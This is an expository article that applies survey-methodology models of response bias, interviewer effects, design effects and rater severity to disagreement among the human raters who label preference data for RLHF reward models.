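# Survey Response Bias and Disagreement among the Human Raters Who Train Reward Models

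## How surveys and reward models use people's answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgments, often from people paid to compare responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paid judges, whom papers call annotators, labelers or raters, often disagree about which of two responses is better.

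Survey answers depend on what people think, but also on the wording of the question, the person asking it and the respondent's habits, such as a tendency to say yes. Survey methodology, the study of how to collect survey data well, has long dealt with these distortions and has produced models of many of them. Raters also answer questions that somebody else has written, so the same models may explain some of their disagreement. How much they can explain depends on how similar rating is to answering a survey.

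### From answers to a population estimate

Suppose a research institute wants to know what share of U.S. adults have no health insurance. It asks a sample of 1,000 adults whether they have any. If 80 say no, the institute estimates that 8% of all U.S. adults are uninsured.

To make that estimate, the institute infers from each answer whether the person really has insurance, and from the 1,000 people what holds for everyone else. *The total survey error framework*, described in the textbook Bit by Bit, likewise divides survey errors into measurement errors (in what people answer) and representation errors (in who answers). A respondent who does not count a public programme as insurance adds a measurement error. An institute that hands out its questionnaire in doctors' waiting rooms adds a representation error, because people there are more likely than others to have insurance.

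Either kind of error can be systematic or random. If the institute repeated its survey 1,000 times with new samples, the estimates would vary, and the size of that variation is called the variance. Their average might also differ from the true share, and that difference is the bias. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias, since a sample of ten thousand patients in waiting rooms would overrepresent insured people as much as a sample of one thousand.

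Measurement errors begin with the way people arrive at an answer. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that introduces machine-learning researchers to survey methodology, summarise a standard account with four steps:

1. Comprehension: the respondent works out what the question and the options mean. Some respondents do not know a word, or take it in a different sense from the one its author had in mind.
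2. Retrieval: the respondent searches memory for relevant information, and may have forgotten part of it.
3. Judgment, or integration: the respondent puts the information together into an answer, which takes effort that not everyone makes.
4. Mapping: the respondent fits the answer to one of the options. Perhaps none fits, or the true answer is embarrassing and the respondent picks another.

People do not always take the steps in order. For instance, reading the options can change a respondent's idea of what the question was about. Some respondents also satisfice, meaning they give an acceptable answer with less effort than a considered one needs.

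A rater comparing two responses goes through much the same steps. The rater decides what "more helpful" means, reads both responses, weighs their merits and chooses a button. Retrieval changes most, because the material is on the screen and the rater relies on memory only for what they already know about the subject.

### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference label records which response a rater preferred. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered raters six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a further option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Developers often discard such detail. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even some projects that used an eight-point scale reduced it to a choice of A or B before training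 the reward model.

The most widely used way of turning these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score rA and response B the score rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), which applies the formula to search results, points out that scores from separate sets of comparisons therefore have no common scale.

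The formula allows for disagreement but does not distinguish between its causes. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A. The best-fitting gap is then the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, which gives back a probability of 0.7. The gap is the same whether all ten raters found the responses nearly equal and wavered, or seven firmly wanted the short answer and three just as firmly wanted the long one. Developers commonly take a majority vote before training, as *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The pair then enters the data as a single label for A, with no record of the split.

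Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, identify three assumptions behind this procedure: each rater has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They consider these assumptions a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better. The assumptions become doubtful for judgments about, say, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may have no settled view.

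Human labels are no longer the only source of training signal. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or whether a response follows an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g". Developers also use language models instead of people to compare responses, and they collect clicks from ordinary users. In 2026, Lambert wrote that many newer teams do without human preference data because it is expensive and difficult to collect, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. Companies still buy human preference labels, human-written prompts, and human work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Wang and colleagues explain that people are kept involved because no program can verify whether a story is engaging. For their dataset they used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, some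 chosen for a relevant degree or software engineering experience.

### What labelling shares with surveys

A labelling task looks much like a web survey. Someone reads a prompt and picks from a closed set of options, and the question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is more helpful?). Eckman and colleagues argue that both need answers that accurately capture each person's judgment, and respondents who represent the relevant population. These needs correspond to the two families of survey error, and labelling projects have trouble with both. For example, people who take up rating work differ from the general public.

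The differences matter as much for judging which survey models apply to raters. A questionnaire contains many different questions and ends after the last one, whereas raters judge one similar item after another, such as a prompt with two responses, and often choose when to stop. Survey questions are mostly about the respondents, while raters mostly judge something other than themselves. However, Eckman and colleagues note that preference labels often do ask for a personal opinion, and they expect that the feedback future models need will resemble opinion surveys even more closely.

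The institute uses its data to estimate a proportion for the population, while the developer uses labels to train a model that predicts labels for responses nobody has rated yet. The developer doesn't need to know what share of the public prefers A on any single item. Eckman and colleagues consider it enough for the labels to represent the population's views across the whole set.

Because of these differences, a habit that is hard to distinguish from an opinion in a survey may show up clearly in labels. A survey respondent typically answers a question once, about his or her own life, so the researcher cannot check the answer against anyone else's. A rater answers the same question about hundreds of items, and other raters can answer it about the same items.

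### Shared bias and varying bias

When two survey respondents give different answers about their insurance, nothing is wrong: one has it and the other does not. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build their account of labelling on this contrast. In a survey each person has a true value, whereas in labelling the true value belongs to the item, and two different labels for one item call for an explanation. They write a label as a sum:

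label = true value of the item + error tied to the item + tendency of the rater + noise of the occasion

Subtracting one rater's label from another's for the same item removes the true value and the item's error, because both labels contain them. Only the differences between the raters' tendencies and between their occasions remain. A bias that all raters share therefore produces agreement, however large it is, and only a bias that varies between raters, occasions or presentations makes them disagree.

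Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with claims that raters mark as true, false or unverifiable. Two raters give an ambiguous claim about coffee and depression the same wrong label, so they agree. A rater with medical knowledge always labels a claim about vitamin D correctly and a colleague always labels it incorrectly, so they consistently disagree. A rater who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still press the wrong button once when tired.

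When raters choose between two responses, a shared bias can raise or lower their agreement, because it can make the choice more one-sided or closer. Suppose two responses are equally good, one long and one short, and each rater chooses either with probability 0.5. Two such raters agree half the time. If all raters share a liking for length that raises the probability of choosing the long response to 0.8, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but their labels are worse. If the short response had been better and would have received 80% of choices without the bias, the same liking would have brought both probabilities to 0.5 and lowered agreement from 68% to 50%. Even then, raters choose differently from one another because of something that varies between people or moments.

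A bias that raters share can make them agree more or less, depending on how the responses are presented. If raters tend to favour the response on the left, this adds agreement when they all see the same response there, but pulls them towards different responses when the software shuffles the sides for each rater. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) shuffled the sides for each of the 300 people comparing responses and found no preference for either side.

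Raters can disagree without being biased. For example, two raters may hold different standards of what counts as offensive and apply them faithfully. Chew and colleagues add a term for this, a personal truth that differs from the group's. The label alone does not show whether a rater who often chooses "offensive" has a stricter standard or just a habit of choosing it.

They also estimated the size of the components, using 500 items for which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. They counted any label that differed from the consensus as an error. Error rates varied most between items. An item one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about twice the odds of an error, while the same difference raised the odds by about 35% for raters and about 25% for labelling rounds. Four raters are very few for estimating how raters differ. Because the consensus was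 treated as the truth, a mistake that all four raters made also counted as a correct label.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is how often two labels for the same item match. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of RLHF, raters comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Raters choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

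Agreement rates depend heavily on the items being compared. The summarization researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion clears up misreadings, but it may also lead people to give in to each other.

Percent agreement also misleads when nearly all labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one rater accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but two raters who accepted almost everything without reading it would agree about as often. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance between two raters, was 0.

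Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters and copes with missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the disagreement observed and De the disagreement to expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. If raters agree on 73% of comparisons and use both options equally often, Do is 0.27, De is 0.5 and alpha is 0.46. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Like the percentage, alpha takes no account of shared bias: raters who always chose the longer response would score a perfect 1.

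Agreement between raters on preference data varies widely. The weighted kappa in the table penalises a disagreement more when the two labels are further apart on the scale.

| Dataset | Labels | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferRead (de Langis and colleagues) | Three raters per pair | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Four raters per pair, all labels kept | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
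| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Three to five raters per pair, all labels kept | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Three to five raters per pair, after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

The filtering accounts for at least part of the jump in the last row. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each item, and dropped the item if even those were more than two points apart. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the first three labels are kept and agree almost perfectly, while the labels from the two raters who preferred the other response are dropped. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control, but the published value doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Zhang and colleagues kept every label and found that raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2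 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

Some datasets have only one rater per item, so nobody can calculate how much raters disagree. The collection from which de Langis and colleagues took their items was originally one of these. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

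Repeated labels from the same person help researchers find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from stable differences between them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the overall figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Still, people who change their own minds this often will also disagree with their colleagues, even if no lasting difference separates them. Researchers therefore have to compare how often raters contradict one another with how often they contradict themselves on the same items.

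## Interviewer effects and the raters who take the interviewer's place

When someone asks survey questions aloud, the answers depend partly on who that person is and how they ask. Survey methodologists call this an interviewer effect, and it matters because relatively few people collect many answers. *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) reports that 3,715 interviewers questioned 54,673 respondents in the 2012 round of that survey, which is held face to face every two years. Most labelling projects have no interviewer, since raters read the task on a screen. But much of the statistics of interviewing is still relevant to raters, because relatively few of them produce many labels.

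### How interviewers change answers

Interviewers can affect survey results at every stage of their work. West and Blom (2017) review these stages in order in their research synthesis *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, from listing and contacting households to recruiting respondents, asking the questions and processing the data.

Interviewers differ in how many people, and which people, they persuade to take part. An interviewer who gets on well with pensioners will record many answers from them. Even if those answers are all honest, they may differ from the ones a colleague collects.

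During the interview, how interviewers read questions and probe answers matters most. Survey organisations usually train interviewers to read each question exactly as written and to follow up an unclear answer without suggesting a better one, but interviewers do not always manage this. If a respondent hesitates about health insurance, "So you're covered through your job?" suggests an answer, while "What kind of insurance is that?" does not. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis of over 100 outcomes in the U.S. National Health Interview Survey. Interviewers affected the answers more when questions were long, hard to read or on difficult topics, and fast interviewers had larger effects than slow ones.

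An interviewer who must follow a strict script cannot explain a question that a respondent has misunderstood, so some surveys let interviewers clarify questions in their own words. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports that several studies found that this reduces bias in answers to complex questions. But interviewers may explain the same question differently.

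Respondents react to the interviewer as a person. They may avoid giving an opinion that could offend the interviewer, or the interviewer's presence may bring certain images to mind as they form an answer.

### Effects of the interviewer's race and sex

Some of these reactions are large. Sundström and Stockemer (2022), in *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, analysed interviews with more than 53,000 people in 36 African countries. Respondents chose between the statement that men make better political leaders and the statement that women should have the same chance of being elected. The estimated probability that a man very strongly supported equal chances was 30% with a male interviewer and 40% with a female one. Among women the difference was about 8 points. The interviewer's sex made no difference to answers about trust in the president or the state of the economy. Interviewers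 worked in mixed teams and alternated between male and female respondents, so female interviewers probably did not meet more egalitarian people than male interviewers did.

The same effect barely appears in Europe. Stefkovics (2026), in *Gender-of-Interviewer Effects in the Measurement of Gender Attitudes*, examined 28,567 interviews from 18 countries and found only limited evidence that the interviewer's gender shifted answers. In Hungary, where the interviewers also filled in the questionnaire themselves, Stefkovics and Messing (2026), in *He Said, She Said*, found no direct effect of the interviewer's gender, but the interviewer's attitudes often strongly predicted the respondent's. Some of this similarity may have existed before the interview, since interviewers tend to work near home and may share local beliefs with their respondents.

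Changes in the interviewing staff can create a false trend in survey results. Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988), in *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, studied Black respondents in the U.S. National Election Studies. Those with white interviewers expressed much more warmth towards white people than those with Black interviewers did. Between 1976 and 1984, Black respondents also seemed to feel less and less close to other Black people, but this trend was an artefact of changes in the racial composition of the interviewing staff.

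A difference in the answers that interviewers record does not prove that respondents adapted their answers to the interviewer. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, pooled 36 polls from the 2008 U.S. presidential campaign. Among registered voters, 43.9% of those who spoke to a Black interviewer intended to vote for Barack Obama, against 42.0% of those who spoke to a white interviewer. They attribute 78% of the effect to recruitment, because Black interviewers had interviewed a larger proportion of Black respondents. Telephone respondents also may not know the interviewer's race. When Pew Research Center (2017) asked white respondents with white interviewers to guess the interviewer's race, 20% guessed wrong and 12% offered no guess.

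### Interviewer bias and interviewer variance

Interviewers can shift an estimate in one direction (interviewer bias), make it less stable (interviewer variance), or both. Suppose an institute wants to know how many people lack health insurance and tells its interviewers to remind respondents that public programmes count as insurance. If every interviewer forgets the reminder, the estimate will be too high, and hiring more interviewers of the same kind will not correct it. If only some forget, the estimate will still be too high on average, but it will also depend on which interviewers the institute happened to hire.

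The institute can detect interviewer variance by comparing its interviewers with one another, but it needs outside information, such as insurers' records, to detect a bias that they all share. Detecting a bias that all raters share also requires outside information.

An interviewer's sex or race can add bias or variance, depending on the makeup of the staff. An all-female staff would have shifted the African answers on women leaders in one direction, whereas a mixed staff adds variance because the answers differ from one interviewer to another. In the survey that Sundström and Stockemer used, men conducted 27% of the interviews in South Africa and 75% in Cameroon, so a comparison of the two countries' attitudes partly reflects the sex of their interviewers.

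### How much interviewers differ

The usual measure of interviewer variance is the intra-interviewer correlation, written rho. The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as

rho = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

If rho is 0, it makes no difference who asks. If rho is 1, all respondents of the same interviewer give the same answer.

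Most values of rho are small. Olson and colleagues report a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, found averages between 0.002 and 0.02 in nine telephone surveys. Rho can be much higher in face-to-face surveys. Beullens and Loosveldt averaged it over 48 questions for each country in the European Social Survey and found 0.02 in Finland in every round, but 0.28 in Lithuania in 2012.

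Interviewer effects also depend on the type of question. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?*, compared 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations for 984 questions from ten rounds of the same survey in 28 countries. They coded each question's features by hand and tested which ones predicted a high correlation. Questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially prone to interviewer effects, as were questions late in the interview and those with showcards, printed cards that respondents look at while answering. A rater who compares two responses for helpfulness is also making a non-factual judgment, often after many others. It is therefore plausible that preference labels depend on who does the judging, although the study concerns interviewers' influence on other people's answers.

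### Kish's design effect

Even a small rho can be costly when each interviewer conducts many interviews. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the cost in 1965. It follows from a simple model, which Zins and Burgard (2020) set out in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*:

answer = overall mean + effect of the interviewer + everything else

Suppose R interviewers question m respondents each, so that there are n = R × m answers. The formula then takes four steps:

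1. Let V be the variance of a single answer. The interviewer's effect contributes rho × V, and everything else contributes the rest.
2. Two answers collected by the same interviewer contain the same interviewer effect, so their covariance is rho × V. Answers collected by different interviewers have a covariance of 0.
3. The sum of one interviewer's m answers has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Together they come to m × V × [1 + (m − 1) rho].
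4. The sum of all n answers has R times this variance. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean, (V / n) × [1 + (m − 1) rho].

V / n is the variance the mean would have if every respondent had a different interviewer. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the sharing of interviewers increases that variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) rho

With 50 interviews per interviewer and a rho of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. The variance of the mean almost doubles, and the standard error, which is its square root, rises by about 40%. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would yield an equally precise mean. For 1,000 interviews, the effective sample size is about 505.

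Researchers who use survey data often ignore interviewer effects. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 articles from 2013 that drew on the European Social Survey. Thirteen contained the word "interviewer", but none used it to discuss interviewer effects.

### Why rho requires random assignment

The model assumes that, without interviewer effects, interviewers would have obtained similar answers. This assumption fails when they question different kinds of people. If one interviewer covers a rich district and another a poor one, they will report different rates of insurance even if both work perfectly. Calculating rho would wrongly count the difference between the districts as an interviewer effect. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects without random assignment, calls the resulting correlations "spurious".

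The remedy is to assign respondents to interviewers at random, which survey methodologists call interpenetration. Each interviewer then gets a comparable group, apart from chance differences. A national face-to-face survey can rarely afford this, because interviewers would have to travel all over the country. Random assignment can also fail, for example when an organisation gives difficult cases to its most experienced staff, or when interviewers differ in whom they manage to recruit.

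The high European values are therefore uncertain. Beullens and Loosveldt tried to remove differences between places by controlling for region and population density. This reduced the interviewer variance only slightly in most countries with a high rho, which suggests that interviewers cause much of it, but districts within a region can still differ. *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) provides better evidence from a survey on fear of crime with random assignment within areas. The median design effect was 2.0, and most of it came from interviewers.

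Even with random assignment, estimates of rho can be unstable when there are few interviewers. Groves and Magilavy found this with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of their surveys used, and they had to combine estimates across questions and surveys. A labelling project with 40 raters would face the same problem.

### Raters as clusters

The model applies to labelling with the rater in place of the interviewer, the item in place of the respondent and the label in place of the answer. Labels from the same rater resemble one another because they share the rater's habits and standards, such as severity (a stable tendency to give low scores). The derivation of the design effect also holds for labels, because it requires only clusters of measurements that share a common influence.

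The causes of interviewer effects carry over to raters less well than the arithmetic does. A respondent might adapt an answer to the interviewer's race or sex, but a written response cannot adapt to the rater. Items also cannot refuse to take part, though something like recruitment occurs when raters skip items or choose their tasks. The most important difference is that an interviewer influences somebody else's answer, whereas a rater gives the answer. Rho could therefore be much higher for raters than for interviewers, and survey values cannot show whether it is.

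Chew and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error rise by about 35% for each standard deviation of difference between raters. By a rough calculation, raters would then account for about 2% of the variance in errors on the log-odds scale of a logistic model, compared with about 12% for items. The 2% figure is unreliable because the study had only four raters, and preference labels may behave differently from errors.

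Suppose nevertheless that rho is 0.02 and a developer buys 32,000 labels, each for a different pair of responses, to estimate how often people prefer the longer response. If 40 raters supply 800 labels each, the design effect is 1 + 799 × 0.02, or 16.98, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,880 independent labels. If 6,400 raters supply 5 each, the design effect is 1.08 and this effective number of labels rises to about 29,600. The next table gives the effective number for other illustrative values.

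| Who supplies the 32,000 labels | rho = 0.005 | rho = 0.02 | rho = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 raters, 800 labels each | 6,400 | 1,880 | 400 |
| 400 raters, 80 labels each | 22,900 | 12,400 | 3,600 |
| 6,400 raters, 5 labels each | 31,400 | 29,600 | 22,900 |

More labels from the same 40 people would hardly help. As m grows, the effective number approaches a limit of the number of raters divided by rho, here 40 / 0.02 = 2,000. New raters raise this limit, but they may need training, and a developer has little chance of noticing a careless rater from only five labels.

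Uneven workloads reduce the effective number of labels further. Zins and Burgard derive a more general formula that replaces m with the sum of the squared workloads divided by n. If 20 of the 40 raters supply 1,500 labels each and the other 20 supply 100 each, m rises from 800 to about 1,410 and the effective number falls from about 1,880 to about 1,090.

Random assignment is much easier in labelling than in a national survey, because software can send any item to any rater. Several raters can also judge the same item, so that differences between items cannot explain why their labels differ. Still, projects have good reasons not to assign everything at random. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, recruited some raters for their software engineering experience. If such raters judge only code and others judge only stories, a difference between the two groups may come from the material rather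 than the raters. A developer can avoid this by randomising within each subject or by giving all raters a small common set of items.

### From a mean to a reward model

Kish's formula applies to a mean, such as the share of comparisons that the longer response wins. A reward model has many parameters, which together determine how its score changes with the content of a response. The formula therefore does not show that a developer with 40 raters has in effect trained the model on 1,880 labels.

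Interviewers can add much less variance to a regression slope, which estimates how one variable changes with another, than to a mean, but they can also distort the slope itself. Beullens and Loosveldt estimated the relationships between 50 randomly chosen pairs of survey questions, with and without an adjustment for interviewers. In Ukraine, where rho averaged more than 0.20, the adjustment increased the variance of the slopes by 17%. A rho of 0.23 and the survey's overall workload of about 14 interviews per interviewer would nearly quadruple the variance of a mean. The adjustment also shrank the slopes by 20% or more on average in Ukraine and three other countries. If one interviewer pushes the answers to two questions upwards and another pushes both downwards, the questions can seem more closely related than they are.

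In a reward model, the loss of information can also be negligible for one parameter and severe for another. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a rater's low opinion of all responses cancels out when the rater compares two of them. A rater's special liking for long responses does not cancel out, and it affects how much the model rewards length. If such likings vary widely among 40 raters, the reward for length depends on which 40 the developer hired, and collecting more labels from the same raters will not solve this.

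Developers can measure the problem without a formula by retraining the reward model several times, each time leaving out some randomly chosen raters and all their labels, and seeing how far the scores move. Leaving out random labels instead would understate the uncertainty, because every rater would remain in the data. The test requires a record of who gave each label. Olson and colleagues likewise ask survey organisations to publish at least an anonymous number for each interviewer.

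### What else could act as the interviewer

The instructions, the interface and the company that usually manages the raters may each influence labels as an interviewer influences survey answers. A project often has only one of each, so their influence is the same for all raters. It produces bias without interviewer variance, and a developer cannot detect it from the project's own data. The developer would have to compare labels collected with different instructions, interfaces or companies, ideally with raters assigned to them at random.

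The survey evidence on labelling instructions is indirect. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues found that question characteristics explained a significant part of the variation in rho, so the design of a question affects how much the interviewer can influence the answers. Vague labelling instructions may similarly increase a rater's influence on the labels. A supervisor who answers raters' questions about the instructions is the closest equivalent to an interviewer, particularly if different teams receive different explanations.

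Evidence on the interface is mixed. The survey result on showcards suggests that how options are presented can matter, but the side on which a response appeared made no difference in the study by de Langis and colleagues.

Polling organisations offer a parallel to the companies that supply raters. Kim and colleagues found that Gallup's 2008 polls recorded less support for Obama than those of two other organisations. Black interviewers had conducted 9.7% of Gallup's interviews, compared with 18.7% and 37.4% for the others. The racial makeup of the interviewing staffs may have contributed to the gap, but the organisations differed in other ways too.

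A small correlation within each company could matter a great deal, because a company's cluster contains the labels of all its raters. *The anchoring method* gives a design effect for interviewers grouped within areas, and the same formula works for raters grouped within companies:

1 + rho_company × (J × m − 1) + rho_rater × (m − 1)

J is the number of raters per company. Suppose the 40 raters with 800 labels each are split between two companies, and rho is 0.005 for companies and 0.02 for raters. The design effect rises from about 17 to about 97, and the 32,000 labels are worth only about 330 independent labels. These values are invented, and nobody could reliably estimate the company correlation from two companies.

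A chatbot is most like an interviewer when the rater converses with it before judging its responses. Unlike a fixed text, it reacts to what the rater writes, and its earlier replies may change what the rater asks for or expects. Olson and colleagues mention an experiment by Conrad and colleagues in which animated interviewers spoke in recorded human voices. An interviewer's apparent race affected how strongly respondents opposed racial preferences in hiring, but its apparent gender had no effect. So people can react to a figure on a screen somewhat as they do to a human interviewer, even when they know it is not human. Whether raters also spare a chatbot's feelings is a question about social desirability. The experiment did not involve ratings of a chatbot, and its figures had faces and voices, which many chatbots lack.

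## Severe raters, lenient raters and different uses of the scale

Scoring responses is nearly the same work as marking essays, and psychologists and educational testers have studied the habits of essay examiners for decades. They have built models that estimate these habits and remove their effects from the marks. The models also work well for raters who score responses, but they explain much less when raters choose between two responses, because severity, the best-known habit, then has no effect.

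### Habits in scoring

Severe raters give lower scores than their colleagues, whatever the quality of the response, and lenient raters give higher ones. Other habits affect the spread of a rater's scores. A rater with a central tendency stays near the middle, for example by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, while an extreme responder mostly uses the ends. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) note that central tendency hides differences between AI systems and extreme responding exaggerates them.

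Halo occurs when one impression affects several scores. A rater who likes a response's clear layout may also give it a high score for accuracy without checking the facts. Halo is hard to distinguish from real quality, since a response that is good in one respect is often good in others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed data in which raters scored summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The internal consistency of the four scores averaged 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Halo could produce this figure, but so could summaries that really were good or bad in every respect. A project could find out by having a different person score each criterion, so that one person's impression couldn't affect several scores.

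Testing companies reduce these habits through training. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in big pools of experienced examiners, and they suspect that the smaller, temporary pools common in AI work do worse. How much raters differ in severity also depends on the question. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses human reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent. Reviewers differed in severity when they judged a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all when they noted an event, such as a frozen video. Differences between fortnightly batches of recordings explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

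### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modelled the chance that a student answers a test question correctly as depending on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model adds the person who does the marking:

log(Pk / Pk−1) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold

Pk is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pk−1 the probability of the score just below it. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher score against the lower one. On the right side:

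- Ability is the quality of the thing judged, here a response.
- Difficulty belongs to the criterion. If high scores for accuracy are harder to earn than high scores for fluency, accuracy has the greater difficulty.
- Severity belongs to the rater.
- The threshold belongs to the step from k−1 to k. Going from 6 to 7 may take more than going from 3 to 4.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the step from 4 to 5 has a threshold of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 1.5, so a 5 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 4. For a severe rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

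Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds, so the model can also represent central tendency, which is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit gives the top score only to an outstanding response and the bottom score only to a terrible one, so that rater's thresholds lie far apart.

The model can tell whether a low score reflects a severe rater or a poor response only if raters score some of the same responses and the project records who gave each score. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita and Welty, 2026) reports that evaluations typically collect three to five labels per item but lack persistent identifiers for raters.

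The word "severity" can mislead when raters judge harm. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. Higher scores meant more hateful, so a rater with high severity in the model called fewer comments hateful, which most people would call lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol also placed nine language models on the human scale, and all nine had lower severity than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily.

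### Why severity cancels in a comparison

A simpler formula makes it easier to compare scores with choices. Let q be the quality of a response and let rater j give it the score

score = aj + bj × q

Here aj is the rater's general level, low for a severe rater and high for a lenient one, and bj is how strongly the rater's scores respond to quality. If the same rater scores response A and response B, the difference between the scores is

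(aj + bj × qA) − (aj + bj × qB) = bj × (qA − qB)

The general level aj has disappeared, while bj remains. The table shows what this means for two raters with the same bj.

| Rater | aj | bj | Score for A (q = 4) | Score for B (q = 3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The raters are two points apart on each response, but both prefer A by one point. Now suppose the numbers are harm scores and each rater flags any response they score above 3.5. The lenient rater flags both responses and the severe rater flags neither, so their yes/no labels never match. If they had to choose the more harmful response, both would choose A.

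The same cancellation is exact in the Rasch model, where a rater with severity s judges A and B separately, saying yes to A with odds of exp(qA − s) and to B with odds of exp(qB − s). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the rater says yes only to A rather than only to B. These odds are exp(qA − qB), which doesn't depend on s and is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

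Differences in bj do remain, but they cause little disagreement when raters only choose between A and B. If the severe rater has a bj of 0.5 and the lenient rater has a bj of 1.5, they score A above B by 0.5 and 1.5 points, so both still lean towards A. In the Bradley-Terry model they choose A with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.82, and they agree 58% of the time. If both had a bj of 1, they would agree 61% of the time. They would disagree more often about how much better A is, since one sees a slight advantage and the other a large one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a similar factor for preference labels, which equals 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who chooses at random.

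A low bj can also have two causes. Some raters barely notice differences in quality, so their choices are erratic. Others notice the differences but dislike giving very high or very low numbers. When raters simply choose between responses, they don't give numbers, so this kind of central tendency should disappear, along with severity.

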